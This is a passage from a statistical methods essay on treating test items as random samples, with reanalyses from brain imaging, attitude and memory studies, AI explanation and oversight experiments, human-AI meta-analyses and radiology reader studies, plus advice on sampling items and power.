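A conclusion from a study with few items can still hold for other items, so we can't tell how many published conclusions are wrong by counting risky designs. Researchers can check a conclusion in three ways. Reanalysing the original data with item effects shows whether the evidence was strong enough to support a claim about other items. Repeating the study with new items tests that claim directly, but only on those items. Combining many studies in a meta-analysis measures how much results vary between studies, whatever the cause.

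### Reanalyses in psychology

The largest reductions come from brain imaging. In *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni reanalysed scans of 111 people who had looked at 20 faces, half of them angry and half fearful, and three geometric shapes. In the amygdala, a region that responds to emotion, the difference between faces and shapes was 26 standard errors from zero in the usual analysis, which ignores differences between pictures in the same category. It fell to 2.8 standard errors in a model that allowed for those differences. The difference between angry and fearful faces fell from 3.3 standard errors to 0.7. With a cut-off of three standard errors, the number of brain regions, out of 100, that distinguished faces from shapes fell from 59 to two, and the number that distinguished angry from fearful faces fell from 27 to none.

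These figures probably overstate the danger for a typical explanation study. In the studies they come from, each picture belongs to only one category, so differences between pictures do not cancel out. The new model was also slightly too conservative. In simulations with 16 pictures that did not differ at all, its test statistics were still about 18% lower.

An effect that loses significance may still be real. The fusiform face area, which is known for responding to faces, was one of the regions that lost significance. Its response varies so much from face to face that 20 faces and three shapes were too few to establish a general difference between the two.

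The reductions were small when a study used many items. In another scanning task, people solved mental arithmetic problems from a set of over 7,000, and the average test statistic across brain regions fell by only 4%. Nearly everyone in that task also heard the same six stories, and the statistic for the stories fell by 45%.

Wolsiefer, Westfall and Judd (2016), in *Modeling stimulus variation in three common implicit attitude tasks*, reanalysed nine data sets with about 3,200 people each. The tasks measure attitudes that people may not report, for example from how quickly they sort words and faces into categories. All nine test statistics had been too large, by about 60% on average (95% interval 11% to 109%), but eight effects remained significant. The ninth was 1.0 standard errors from zero and would not have been significant even if its statistic had been 60% larger.

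The effects survived because they were large and consistent. In the best-known of the three tasks, the Implicit Association Test, the average effect was roughly ten times its standard deviation across items, so it would have the same direction on practically every item. In the heat-map study, by contrast, the average effect was 6 points and the standard deviation across X-rays was nearly 10.

In the questionnaire data that Donnellan and colleagues collected, the link between age and curiosity lost significance, as did the link between age and self-actualization. Older people scored lower on a five-item curiosity scale, with a p-value below 0.001 in the by-participant analysis but 0.063 in a model with item slopes. One item, about enjoying the discussion of abstract concepts, accounted for much of the decline. The team presented these two results because their item slopes varied most, so they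 do not show that such losses are common. Item slopes varied significantly in about two in five of the 84 combinations of a measure and a predictor. In ten combinations, all involving age or gender, the variation was as large as the levels that had clearly produced false positives in simulations.

*Type-1 error inflation in the traditional by-participant analysis to metamemory accuracy* (Murayama, Sakaki and colleagues, 2014) examines how well people predict what they will remember. Fifty people rated how likely they were to recall each of 40 word pairs and then took a memory test. To measure false positives under realistic conditions, the team kept the real test results but replaced the ratings with random numbers, 3,000 times. The by-participant test found a significant link between ratings and recall 15% of the time, compared with 4% or 5% for mixed-effects models. A rate of 15% means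 the reported standard error was too small by a factor of about 1.4.

The real effects nevertheless remained significant in this data set and in two others, and the test statistic rose in two of the three. The mixed-effects model also kept people whom the usual measure has to exclude, such as those who remembered every item. In one data set, the usual measure excluded 25 of 52 people. Differences between the two analyses therefore can't be attributed to adding item effects alone.

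The table shows how many standard errors each effect was from zero before and after the reanalysis. The figures for stories and arithmetic are averages over brain regions.

| Effect | Items | Usual analysis | With item effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces against shapes, amygdala | 23 | 26 | 2.8 |
| Angry against fearful faces, amygdala | 20 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Brain response to stories | 6 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
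| Brain response to arithmetic | Over 7,000 | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Age and curiosity | 5 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Age and self-actualization | 15 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Predicted and actual memory, word pairs | 40 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Predicted and actual memory, Swahili words | 20 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Liking and memory, ice cream flavours | 16 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

We cannot calculate a failure rate from these results because the researchers mostly chose data to illustrate the problem or a new method. The share of effects that lost significance also varied, from none in the memory data to nearly all in the comparison of faces and shapes. Westfall and colleagues drew a random sample of 100 brain-imaging experiments, but only to count how many were exposed to the problem. In 63, the researchers used several stimuli and clearly meant to generalize to others. Every participant got a separate set of stimuli in only six.

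### Reanalyses of AI experiments

No published reanalysis of an experiment on AI explanations or oversight appears to have added item effects, but two have changed other parts of the analysis.

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could question a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either people or the model alone. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues used the data to investigate why. On factual questions from MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong (p = 0.013). In a second data set from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8 (p < 0.001). The averages did not differ in this way in either data set on QuALITY questions, which are about long stories.

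Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered factual questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy would raise accuracy without showing that people can detect a model's errors, and it would stop working once models know everything their overseers know.

However, hard questions could produce the same pattern, since people probably send more messages about them and still get them wrong more often. The reanalysis cannot separate these explanations because it treated about 400 conversations per data set as independent and did not include effects for questions. A model with a random intercept for each question would separate them better, because it would largely compare long and short conversations about the same question. If the second data set used the same questions, it adds less support than it seems to, since the same ones would be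 hard again.

*How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted which of four areas a game-playing AI would attack. The original analysis scored each prediction as right or wrong, while the reanalysis gave partial credit according to how highly the AI itself rated the predicted move. Partial credit can reveal real differences in understanding that right-or-wrong scoring misses, but it does not show whether those differences would appear in other game situations.

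### Repeating a study with new items

Repeating a study with the same items can confirm a false conclusion. Suppose the study in the main example, with 100 people per group, ten items and no true average effect, finds a significant effect, partly because those items happen to favour the explanation. If another team repeats the study with new people and the same ten items, it will find a significant effect in the same direction about 43% of the time, compared with about 12% if it uses ten new items. With the original items and an unlimited number of new people, it would confirm the false result about 98% of the time.

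*Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* points out that the new set of items often has to be larger than the original. It also discusses expanded sets, which combine the original items with new ones. An expanded set helps explain why a replication failed. If the effect reappears on the old items but not on the new ones, the items are probably responsible. If it disappears on both, the first result may have depended on the people or on chance.

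One failed repeat is weak evidence against the original finding if the repeat is as small as the original study. A valid test with ten new items and 100 people per group would miss a real 5-point effect about three quarters of the time.

Changing a study's materials can also reverse its result. For *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* (2020), Landy and colleagues asked fifteen research teams to design studies of the same five questions about moral judgement, negotiation and implicit attitudes, and randomly assigned more than 15,000 people to different versions. For four of the five hypotheses, different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Even for the hypothesis with the most consistent results, the effects ranged from −0.37 to +0.26 standard deviations, a range wider than a conventional medium effect. The combined results from all the versions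 supported two of the five hypotheses.

Participants were randomly assigned, so differences between them can't explain such large reversals, and this is strong evidence that materials matter. *Two Challenges to “Embodied Cognition” Research And How to Overcome Them* adds that the teams preregistered their studies, which rules out selective publication. But the teams chose their own tasks and measures as well as items, so the results show how much can change when researchers redesign a whole study. A new sample of X-rays for the same task would probably change the results less.

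### Two repeats with new tasks

Nourani and colleagues (2021) reported that people who saw an AI's errors early came to distrust it, while those who saw it succeed early relied on it too much and made more mistakes. *Human cognitive biases in explanation-based interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this effect of first impressions extends to people who correct an AI's explanations. If it does, they might give worse feedback depending on which explanations they see first.

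The new experiments had 713 participants. Each image was a blurred photograph of a person, with a box showing where the AI had supposedly found the face. People had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 images, and the box was right on 60% of them. The AI's errors came mostly in the first half for one group, mostly in the second half for another, and were spread evenly for a third.

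The order made almost no difference. People's boxes covered an average of 76%, 75% and 76% of the face in the three groups. On a seven-point scale of trust and perceived accuracy, the group that saw the errors early averaged 3.06 and the group that saw them late averaged 3.13. The 95% interval for that difference (early minus late) is about −0.33 to +0.19, so a large effect on trust in this task is unlikely. In the second experiment, the order of two separate sessions also had little effect.

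The only clear order effect was on difficult images that the AI got wrong. People who had seen the errors early agreed slightly less with the AI's boxes on these images (an average overlap of 19%, against 24% in each of the other groups). There were only eight such images. The gap between the early and late groups is nearly four standard errors from zero if we count only variation between people, but it would be only about 2.3 standard errors from zero if the gap also varied between images with a standard deviation of 5 points.

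The published model had random intercepts for images but no random slopes, so it treated the order effect as identical on every image. It based the comparisons between orders on nearly 13,000 answers, but based the comparison of easy and difficult images on the 40 images, with 36 error degrees of freedom. The team also used one fixed sequence of images for each group, so even the small effect could have come from early errors in general or from something about those particular sequences.

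Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a serious problem for this kind of feedback. That seems right for finding faces in photographs, but the earlier result was not necessarily a false positive. In the 2021 experiment, people chose which items to inspect and could not correct the AI. Both results could be correct for their own tasks, in which case the general claim about first impressions would be wrong.

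Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments with questions that require specialized knowledge, because Bowman's participants may have succeeded by knowing things the model did not. In one, 192 people each answered four questions with the help of a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of the questions. Reading arguments for both possible answers first gave no overall advantage, though it improved accuracy when the model was wrong. In the other, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. As with first impressions, the benefit seems to depend on conditions that the original conclusion did not mention.

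### What meta-analyses add

A meta-analysis can include far more tasks and AI systems than one experiment. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured each result with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

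*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a meta-analysis that updates itself, using AI agents to find papers and extract the results. In October 2026 it included 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost none in the earlier analysis. Its averages, +0.53 and −0.35, were similar to the earlier ones.

The true effect in a new experiment could be far from these averages. A prediction interval gives the range in which it should fall 95% of the time. The 2024 analysis estimated the variance of the true effects at 0.40 for the comparison with people alone, which gives a standard deviation of 0.63 and an interval of 0.64 ± 1.24, or about −0.6 to +1.9. For the comparison with the better of the two, the variance is 1.19 and the interval is about −2.4 to +1.9. If these variances leave out some of the variation between results of the same experiment, the true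 intervals are wider.

The 2026 paper reports neither a variance nor a prediction interval, but we can estimate the standard deviation of the experiments' results from the standard error of their average. The standard error is roughly the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of experiments. For the comparison with people alone, the standard error is 0.041 and there are 451 experiments, so the standard deviation is about 0.041 × √451, or 0.87. Removing the small part due to sampling error leaves about 0.83. The same method gives about 0.60 for the comparison with the better of the two.

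| Comparison | Analysis | Average effect | Rough prediction interval | New experiments with an effect in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With people alone | 2024 | +0.64 | −0.6 to +1.9 | 16% |
| With people alone | 2026 | +0.53 | −1.1 to +2.2 | 26% |
| With the better of the two | 2024 | −0.23 | −2.4 to +1.9 | 42% |
| With the better of the two | 2026 | −0.35 | −1.6 to +0.9 | 28% |

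All four averages differ significantly from zero, but every interval includes large effects in both directions. If a team found a benefit in one experiment and claimed that AI assistance helps people in general, the claim would be right on average but wrong for many uses. The percentages assume that true effects follow a bell curve, but the real distribution probably has more extreme results, since the 2026 analysis identified 49 of its 451 experiments as outliers.

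### Items are only one source of the variation

Both meta-analyses separate variation within experiments from variation between them. Results vary within an experiment because researchers test several kinds of help or measure several outcomes. The meta-analyses use averages over items, so they don't include results for individual items. An experiment's choice of items shifts its average, which makes item variation part of the variation between experiments. But experiments also differ in their tasks, participants, AI systems and measures, and a meta-analysis of averages cannot separate the contributions of these differences.

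The main example gives a rough idea of how much the choice of items might contribute to the variance of 0.40 in the 2024 analysis. With ten items and a 10-point spread in the effect across items, the choice of items shifts a study's result with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. Dividing this by the standard deviation of people's scores, about 17 points, gives 0.18 on the scale of Hedges' g. The square of 0.18 is 0.03, or about 8% of the variance. With a 20-point spread, the share would be about a third. Changing the task or the AI system therefore probably changes results more than drawing new items for the same task.

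Part of the variation also comes from the g scale, because the same gain in accuracy produces a larger g when each person judges more items. In the main example, a gain of 5 percentage points gives a g of 0.29 with ten items per person and 0.42 with fifty.

The 2026 analysis reports that about 93% of the variation between results (I²) reflects real differences rather than sampling error. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because the sampling errors mostly reflect differences between people. If the correct standard errors were 1.63 times as large, as in the main example, I² would be about 81%. The confidence interval for the average is more trustworthy as long as the experiments use different items, because differences between items then add to the variation between results, which the interval takes into account.

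Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from an AI in experiments where it explained its answers (p = 0.002), but they describe this result as exploratory. Experiments with explanations may also use different tasks or better AI systems, and the analysis did not correct for comparing many features. Smaller experiments also tend to report larger benefits from AI over people working alone, which may be a sign of selective publication.

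### From reported p-values to a failure rate

Without reanalyses of the experiments themselves, we can estimate how often their conclusions fail only by assuming how much effects vary between items. In the main example, with 100 people per group and ten shared items, the true standard error is 1.63 times the reported one. A result with a reported p-value of 0.05 is 1.96 reported standard errors from zero, but only 1.2 true standard errors (1.96/1.63), so its correct p-value is about 0.23. A reported p-value of 0.01 becomes about 0.11, and 0.001 becomes about 0.04. The correct p-value is below 0.05 only if the reported one is below about 0.0014.

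The table applies the same calculation to other study sizes, always with a 10-point spread in the effect across items. The last column shows the share of significant results that would lose significance in a correct analysis, assuming the true average effect is just large enough for the by-participant calculation to give 80% power.

| People per group | Items | True standard error ÷ reported | 0.05 becomes | 0.01 becomes | 0.001 becomes | Significant results lost |
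|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 1.11 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 8% |
| 100 | 50 | 1.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 23% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.63 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 42% |
| 400 | 10 | 2.77 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 74% |

These lost results all come from real effects, so the last column measures weak evidence rather than false conclusions. To estimate false conclusions, we also have to assume how many of the tested explanations have no average effect. If half have none and the other half have an effect of the size just described, about 6% of significant results would be false positives with a valid test and 80% power. With the by-participant test and ten items, the figure is about 25% for 100 people per group and about 42% for 400. With 200 items and 100 people per group, it is about 9%.

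The spread across items matters just as much. If it is 5 points instead of 10, the figure for ten items and 100 people per group falls from 25% to about 12%. For experiments of that size, a reasonable estimate is therefore that between one in eight and one in four significant results reflect no average effect on other items of the same kind. The loan experiments had about ten items, while several of the oversight experiments used a hundred or more and should be much closer to the usual error rate. These estimates cover only new items for the same task and AI system, and the meta-analyses suggest that claims about new tasks and systems fail more often.

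Nobody appears to have drawn a random sample of explanation and oversight experiments, refitted each one with item slopes, and counted the conclusions that change. A sample of 100 results would be enough to estimate the share that change to within about 10 percentage points. The main obstacle is that refitting requires every participant's answer to every item, and the researchers who share such detailed data may not be typical of the field.

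## Medical reader studies, which sample both readers and cases

Radiology has had standard methods since the 1990s for treating both people and items as samples. In a multi-reader multi-case study, several radiologists (the readers) interpret scans of the same patients (the cases) under two conditions, such as with and without an AI's help. Companies use these studies to show regulators that a product improves diagnosis, so the results have to hold for doctors and patients outside the study.

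### Five radiologists and 114 patients

A 1993 study led by Carolyn Van Dyke has become a teaching example because its data are public. Five radiologists looked for a tear in the wall of the aorta in 114 patients, 45 of whom had one. Each patient had a spin-echo MRI and a cine MRI, which the radiologist watches as a film. Every radiologist rated every patient on both, using a five-point scale from "definitely no" tear to "definitely" a tear.

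The usual measure of performance is the area under the ROC curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ratings give 100%. It measures how well a radiologist separates the two groups, rather than how readily they suspect disease.

The average area was 94.1% with spin-echo images and 89.7% with cine images, a difference of 4.4 points. All five radiologists did better with spin-echo, by 2.8, 4.7, 1.8, 2.6 and 10.0 points, so the last one accounted for nearly half of the total advantage.

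### How the two standard methods combine readers and cases

The area under the ROC curve describes performance on a whole set of patients, so researchers can't put it into a model of single judgements. In 1992, Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz proposed estimating each patient's contribution by leaving out one patient at a time and recalculating the area. Suppose a radiologist's area is 92.0% with all 114 patients and 91.9% without a particular patient. That patient's "pseudo-value" is 114 × 92.0 − 113 × 91.9, or 103.3, which is above 92.0 because including the patient raised the area. The method then analyses the pseudo-values like ordinary scores, with random effects for readers and cases.

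Obuchowski and Rockette's 1995 method analyses the areas directly. Van Dyke's study has ten, one for each of five radiologists with each of two kinds of scan. The method models each area as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the scan type, an effect of the reader, a reader-by-scan effect and an error. The error comes partly from which patients happened to be in the study and partly from inconsistency in the reader's own judgements. Because all the radiologists judged the same patients, their errors are correlated, and the method estimates these correlations from the data. In a fully crossed study, the two methods are equivalent if both estimate the errors by leaving out one patient at a time (Hillis and Schartz, 2018, *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*).

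Smith, Hillis and Pesce (2023) publish the estimates for Van Dyke's data in *MRMCaov*, a guide to their software. The table gives the estimates in squared percentage points.

| Component | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Reader-by-scan variance | 2.00 |
| Error variance of one area | 8.02 |
| Covariance of errors: same reader, different scan types | 3.47 |
| Covariance of errors: different readers, same scan type | 3.44 |
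| Covariance of errors: different readers, different scan types | 2.39 |

With r readers, the variance of the difference between the two scan types is

**2V(reader-by-scan)/r + 2V(unshared error)/r + 2V(shared error)**

The shared error is common to all readers for one scan type but not for both. It arises because the study's patients happen to suit one scan type better, so it corresponds to the item-by-condition term in the earlier formula. Its variance is 3.44 − 2.39 = 1.05. More patients would reduce it, but more readers would not. The unshared error has a variance of 8.02 − 3.47 − 1.05 = 3.50.

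With five readers, the three terms are 0.8, 1.4 and 2.1, which sum to 4.3. Treating readers as fixed drops the first term, and treating cases as fixed drops the last.

| Treated as a sample | Variance of the difference | Standard error | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers and cases | 4.3 | 2.1 points | −0.04 to 8.8 | 0.052 |
| Cases only | 3.5 | 1.9 points | 0.7 to 8.0 | 0.019 |
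| Readers only | 2.2 | 1.5 points | 0.3 to 8.5 | 0.042 |

The difference is significant if the conclusion is limited to these radiologists or to these patients, but not if it extends to both other radiologists and other patients. The evidence hardly changes between p-values of 0.042 and 0.052, and spin-echo may well be better.

Treating cases as fixed is the same as running a paired t-test on the radiologists' scores, which is a by-participant analysis. Here it leaves out about half of the variance but barely changes the p-value, because the test also has a stricter cut-off. With five readers, it has only four degrees of freedom and requires a difference of 2.8 standard errors, while the test that includes cases has about 15 and requires 2.1. In an explanation study with hundreds of participants, the by-participant test already uses a cut-off close to 1.96, so a stricter cut-off does not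 offset the omitted variance.

The choice of measure made a bigger difference. When Smith and colleagues fitted a smooth ROC curve to the same ratings, the p-value was 0.13. When they instead counted ratings of 3 or more as a diagnosis, the radiologists detected 92% of the tears with spin-echo and 82% with cine (p = 0.02). Both analyses treated readers and cases as random, so doing that correctly doesn't protect against choosing a measure after seeing the results.

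### Planning for both samples

Hillis and Schartz used Van Dyke's data to plan a new study with 80% power to detect a 5-point difference. With five readers, the study would need 213 patients, or 126 if the analysis treated readers as fixed and 166 if it treated cases as fixed. With eight readers, 134 patients would be enough, but with three readers even 2,000 would not. They recommend at least four readers for a claim about readers in general. If a study cannot recruit four, they recommend treating readers as fixed and making a narrower claim.

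They also complain that authors too often fail to state which populations their conclusions cover. Researchers don't always use the right methods, even when those methods are available. *Docs are ROCs* (2020) reports that when researchers average radiologists' sensitivity (the share of diseased patients they detect) and specificity (the share of healthy patients they clear), they almost always calculate the confidence intervals from the number of cases and ignore the number of readers. The opposite omission is common in explanation studies. The textbook chapter *Standalone CAD vs. Radiologists* extends an earlier method for comparing an AI working alone with radiologists, because that method accounted for variation between readers but not between cases.

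### What the FDA asks for

*Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives recommendations to companies that sell software for marking suspicious areas on scans. These nonbinding recommendations address most of the problems described in earlier sections.

- **Readers** should represent the clinicians who will use the product. The guidance warns that a few readers from the same clinic may not.
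- **Cases** should come from the population of patients for whom the product is intended, and the company should not have used them to develop the software. One acceptable method is to take consecutive patients who meet criteria set in advance.
- **Sample sizes** need a statistical and clinical justification for both readers and cases. The guidance gives no minimum for either.
- **Confidence intervals** should account for variation between readers and between cases, and for uncertainty about the correct diagnosis where appropriate.
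- **Claims about a subgroup**, such as patients with small tumours, need enough cases from that subgroup to support them.

Companies should also specify the measures and analysis in advance. The guidance recommends waiting at least four weeks before showing readers the same cases again, so that they don't remember them. It discourages testing a retrained algorithm on old cases, since developers may have adjusted the software to suit those cases.

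The guidance allows companies to include a higher proportion of diseased patients or difficult cases than doctors normally see. But it recommends against choosing cases by how well the software performs on them. That would bias the result, much as picking the ten most favourable X-rays did in the earlier example.

These studies have far fewer readers and more cases than most explanation experiments. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026) lists studies of products approved in Japan. Five of those studies had 10 to 44 readers and 60 to 354 cases. All five reported a significant improvement with AI, as one would expect of products that won approval.

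### Radiologists with AI assistance

A much larger experiment found almost no average benefit. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from 140 radiologists and 324 patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each of 15 findings on chest X-rays, such as an enlarged heart, with and without seeing an AI's estimates. The team measured the benefit as the reduction in a radiologist's average error, on a scale from 0 to 100.

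The estimated benefit of AI ranged from −1.3 to +1.4 points across radiologists. Some of that spread is noise, so the team pulled each estimate towards the average. After this adjustment, the half of the radiologists with the larger estimated benefits gained 0.47 points on average and the other half lost 0.36, so the overall average was close to zero. Radiologists' average errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

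The effect varied much more with the AI's accuracy. When the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the correct probability, which happened about four fifths of the time, radiologists' errors fell by 0.7 points. When it was off by more than 80 points, their errors rose by 16.8 points (95% interval 9.4 to 24.3). In all of these latter cases, the AI overestimated the probability, so its errors were false alarms rather than missed findings.

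Even in a study of this size, the evidence about the worst AI errors comes from very few items. The radiologists made about 215,000 assessments of 4,860 patient-finding pairs, or roughly 44 per pair. Only 371 assessments involved the worst errors, which would amount to about eight pairs if the radiologists assessed all pairs about equally often. The result is good evidence that a badly wrong AI can mislead radiologists, but the 16.8-point figure could be quite different for another eight errors.

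Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. Skill did not predict benefit either when the researchers measured the two on separate cases. When they used the same cases for both, weaker radiologists appeared to gain significantly more (p < 0.001). A radiologist who does badly on a case by chance will usually do better on it the next time, with or without AI, which creates a false link between low skill and high benefit. Researchers who test whether weaker participants gain most from AI explanations could make the same mistake.

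Other research does find that experience matters. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (2026), a review, reports that less experienced readers generally gained the most. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (2026), a meta-analysis on lung nodules, does not establish whether experience matters, because only one included study reported the gain in sensitivity for senior readers and the studies defined "junior" differently. The effect of experience may depend on the task or the AI system.

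Prostate MRI studies also produced mixed results. In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (2025), 61 readers from 17 countries judged 360 examinations, split into six sets of 60. Each set had 8 to 11 readers, who read it both with and without AI. Diagnosis improved with AI, and non-experts gained more than experts. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (2026), six readers judged scans from 100 patients with a commercial AI system, and the area under the ROC curve hardly changed (87% with AI, 86% without, p = 0.73). If the variance components were similar to Van Dyke's, though, a study with six readers would need 170 patients for 80% power to detect even a 5-point gain.

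A third study, *Diagnostic performance of bpMRI versus mpMRI and AI-assisted bpMRI in prostate cancer* (2026), found that less experienced readers became more reluctant to diagnose cancer when they used AI. Their specificity rose from 54% to 67%, but their sensitivity fell from 91% to 83%. On average, they missed 9 of the 53 cancers with AI, compared with 5 without it. Their accuracy still rose from 69% to 74%, so reporting only accuracy would have hidden the additional missed cancers.

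Having many readers doesn't make up for assigning cases poorly. In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 111 radiologists judged 50 X-rays without AI and then 50 different X-rays with it. Their average score rose from 597 to 619 (p < 0.001). The low p-value doesn't rule out that the second set was easier, or that the radiologists did better because they had had more practice by then.

### What carries over to explanation and oversight studies

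Any experiment can follow the medical practice of justifying the number of participants and the number of cases, and stating which populations the conclusion covers. Most explanation studies can use a mixed-effects model instead of the two special methods. The area under the ROC curve would still be useful when participants rate how likely an AI's answer is to be right. A critique that only makes people more suspicious leads them to catch more errors but also to reject more correct answers. The area helps researchers distinguish this effect from a real improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones.

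The advice against choosing cases by the software's performance is harder to follow, because studies of over-reliance need enough AI errors. Researchers can add more errors if they choose them at random, rather than picking ones that people are likely to catch, and report results separately for the AI's right and wrong answers.

Adding AI errors to a study also changes how often a person is right to reject the AI's answer. Suppose a person catches 90% of an AI's errors and wrongly rejects 20% of its correct answers. If the AI is wrong on 40% of the items, 75% of the person's rejections are justified, compared with only about 4% if it is wrong on 1%. The person's 90% and 20% rates may also change with the share of errors. The FDA warns that readers who notice an unusually high rate of disease may change how they judge scans, and people who rarely meet an AI error might become less alert.

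Medical researchers can often establish the correct answer later, for example from a biopsy. Even so, the FDA warns of bias when a study includes only patients with a confirmed diagnosis, since these patients may differ from the rest. This problem is more serious in research on scalable oversight. Its experiments have to use questions with known answers, and no random-effects model can show that the results extend to questions whose answers can't be checked.

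Radiologists are scarce and expensive, but each can judge dozens or hundreds of scans, so adding a few readers can greatly reduce the number of patients needed. Explanation studies with online participants more often have too few distinct items. Oversight experiments with expert judges, such as the 2023 debate study, which had 19 people, are closer to medical reader studies, and researchers have to plan for enough people and enough items.

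## How to design a study whose conclusions generalize

Medical reader studies get much of their reliability from decisions researchers make before recruiting participants. Researchers who study AI explanations and oversight can make most of the same decisions, often at little extra cost. The biggest improvement usually comes from spreading the same number of judgements over many more items.

### Decide what the conclusion will cover

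A team can begin by writing down the conclusion it hopes to publish. "Heat maps improve accuracy" covers every task and every AI model, so supporting it requires a study with several of each. A claim about one task and one model, such as "This model's heat maps help medical students detect pneumonia on emergency-room X-rays," mainly requires enough students and enough X-rays.

The team then needs a sampling frame, which is a list of the items it could use. For the X-ray study, this might be every chest X-ray that three hospitals took in their emergency rooms last year, minus any that the AI's developers used for training. The frame limits the conclusion, so if it contains only X-rays of adults, the result does not extend to children.

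In *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) quote the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who suggested in 1947 that sampling situations properly may matter more than sampling people properly, because people are probably more alike than situations are. By this reasoning, a team that recruits hundreds of participants but picks only ten X-rays by hand has put too little effort into the more important sample.

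### Draw items by strata

The team divides the sampling frame into strata, or categories of items, and draws at random from each, much as in the Mix-and-Match procedure. The strata should nearly always separate items the AI gets right from items it gets wrong, because the effect of an explanation often depends on whether the AI is right. The team can also stratify by difficulty or by the AI's confidence.

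Strata can also make the estimate more precise. Suppose again that the AI was wrong about X-rays 8 to 10 in the invented heat-map study. Whether the AI was right or wrong accounts for 63% of the variation in the ten differences. If the team had decided in advance to use seven correct diagnoses and three wrong ones, only the variation within each group would add to the uncertainty in the estimate for an AI that is right 70% of the time. The standard error would be about 2.4 points instead of 3.7.

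A random sample of X-rays would include very few errors by a good AI, so the team can instead choose 70 at random from those the AI gets right and 30 from those it gets wrong. If the AI is normally right 95% of the time, the team can estimate the average effect in normal use by weighting the effect in the first group by 95% and the effect in the second by 5%. This assumes that people would behave the same way if errors were rarer.

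### Give people different items

Every item should appear in every condition where the research question allows, but no one person has to judge every item. For example, a team could divide 100 X-rays into ten sets of ten and randomly assign 60 people to each set, 30 with heat maps and 30 without.

Each set should contain seven correct diagnoses and three wrong ones. If one set had six errors and another had none, people would have good reason to trust the AI more in the second set, which would add variation unrelated to the heat maps.

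Judd and colleagues point out that, for a fixed number of answers per person, giving each person their own items always provides more power than giving everyone the same ones. If 30 people each judge 15 items, this requires 450 items instead of 15. Researchers who can't find 450 items could form three groups of ten people and give each group its own 15 items, for a total of 45.

Sometimes people and items are grouped, for example when each hospital's doctors judge that hospital's own X-rays. The hospitals are then another random factor, and the study needs enough hospitals as well as enough people and items.

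*WebXAII* (Leguy, Jean and colleagues, 2025) describes a free web tool for experiments on AI explanations that displays stored AI outputs and can assign different material to different groups of users.

### The same 6,000 judgements, used in two ways

A power calculation can use the variances from the earlier example of false positives: 0.01 for people, 0.01 for item-by-condition and 0.20 for the residual. The item-by-condition variance means that the effect varies between X-rays with a standard deviation of 10 points. This time, suppose heat maps raise accuracy by 5 points on average. Each of the two groups has 300 people, and each person judges ten X-rays, for a total of 6,000 judgements.

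If everyone judges the same ten X-rays, the variance of the difference between the groups is

2 × 0.01/300 + 2 × 0.20/3,000 + 0.01/10 = 0.0012

The standard error is therefore about 3.5 points. The true effect is 1.44 standard errors from zero, so the study has about a 30% chance of detecting it.

If the team uses ten balanced sets from a pool of 100 X-rays, only the last term changes:

2 × 0.01/300 + 2 × 0.20/3,000 + 0.01/100 = 0.0003

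The standard error falls to about 1.7 points, which puts the true effect 2.89 standard errors from zero. Power rises to about 82%, well above the maximum of about 35% with ten X-rays.

The table shows the power for other pool sizes and for smaller and larger spreads in the effect. Every row uses 6,000 judgements.

| X-rays in the pool | People per group judging each X-ray | Power if the spread is 5 points | 10 points | 20 points |
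|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 65% | 30% | 12% |
| 20 | 150 | 79% | 47% | 19% |
| 50 | 60 | 89% | 71% | 35% |
| 100 | 30 | 92% | 82% | 53% |
| 200 | 15 | 93% | 89% | 71% |

These figures are normal approximations. A method that accounts for how hard it is to estimate variation from a few items, like the one Judd and colleagues use, lowers the 30% to about 26% but barely changes the 82%. The calculation also assumes that each X-ray appears equally often in both groups and that the analysis models how difficult each X-ray is. Leaving difficulty out of the model would lower power by only a percentage point or two in this example.

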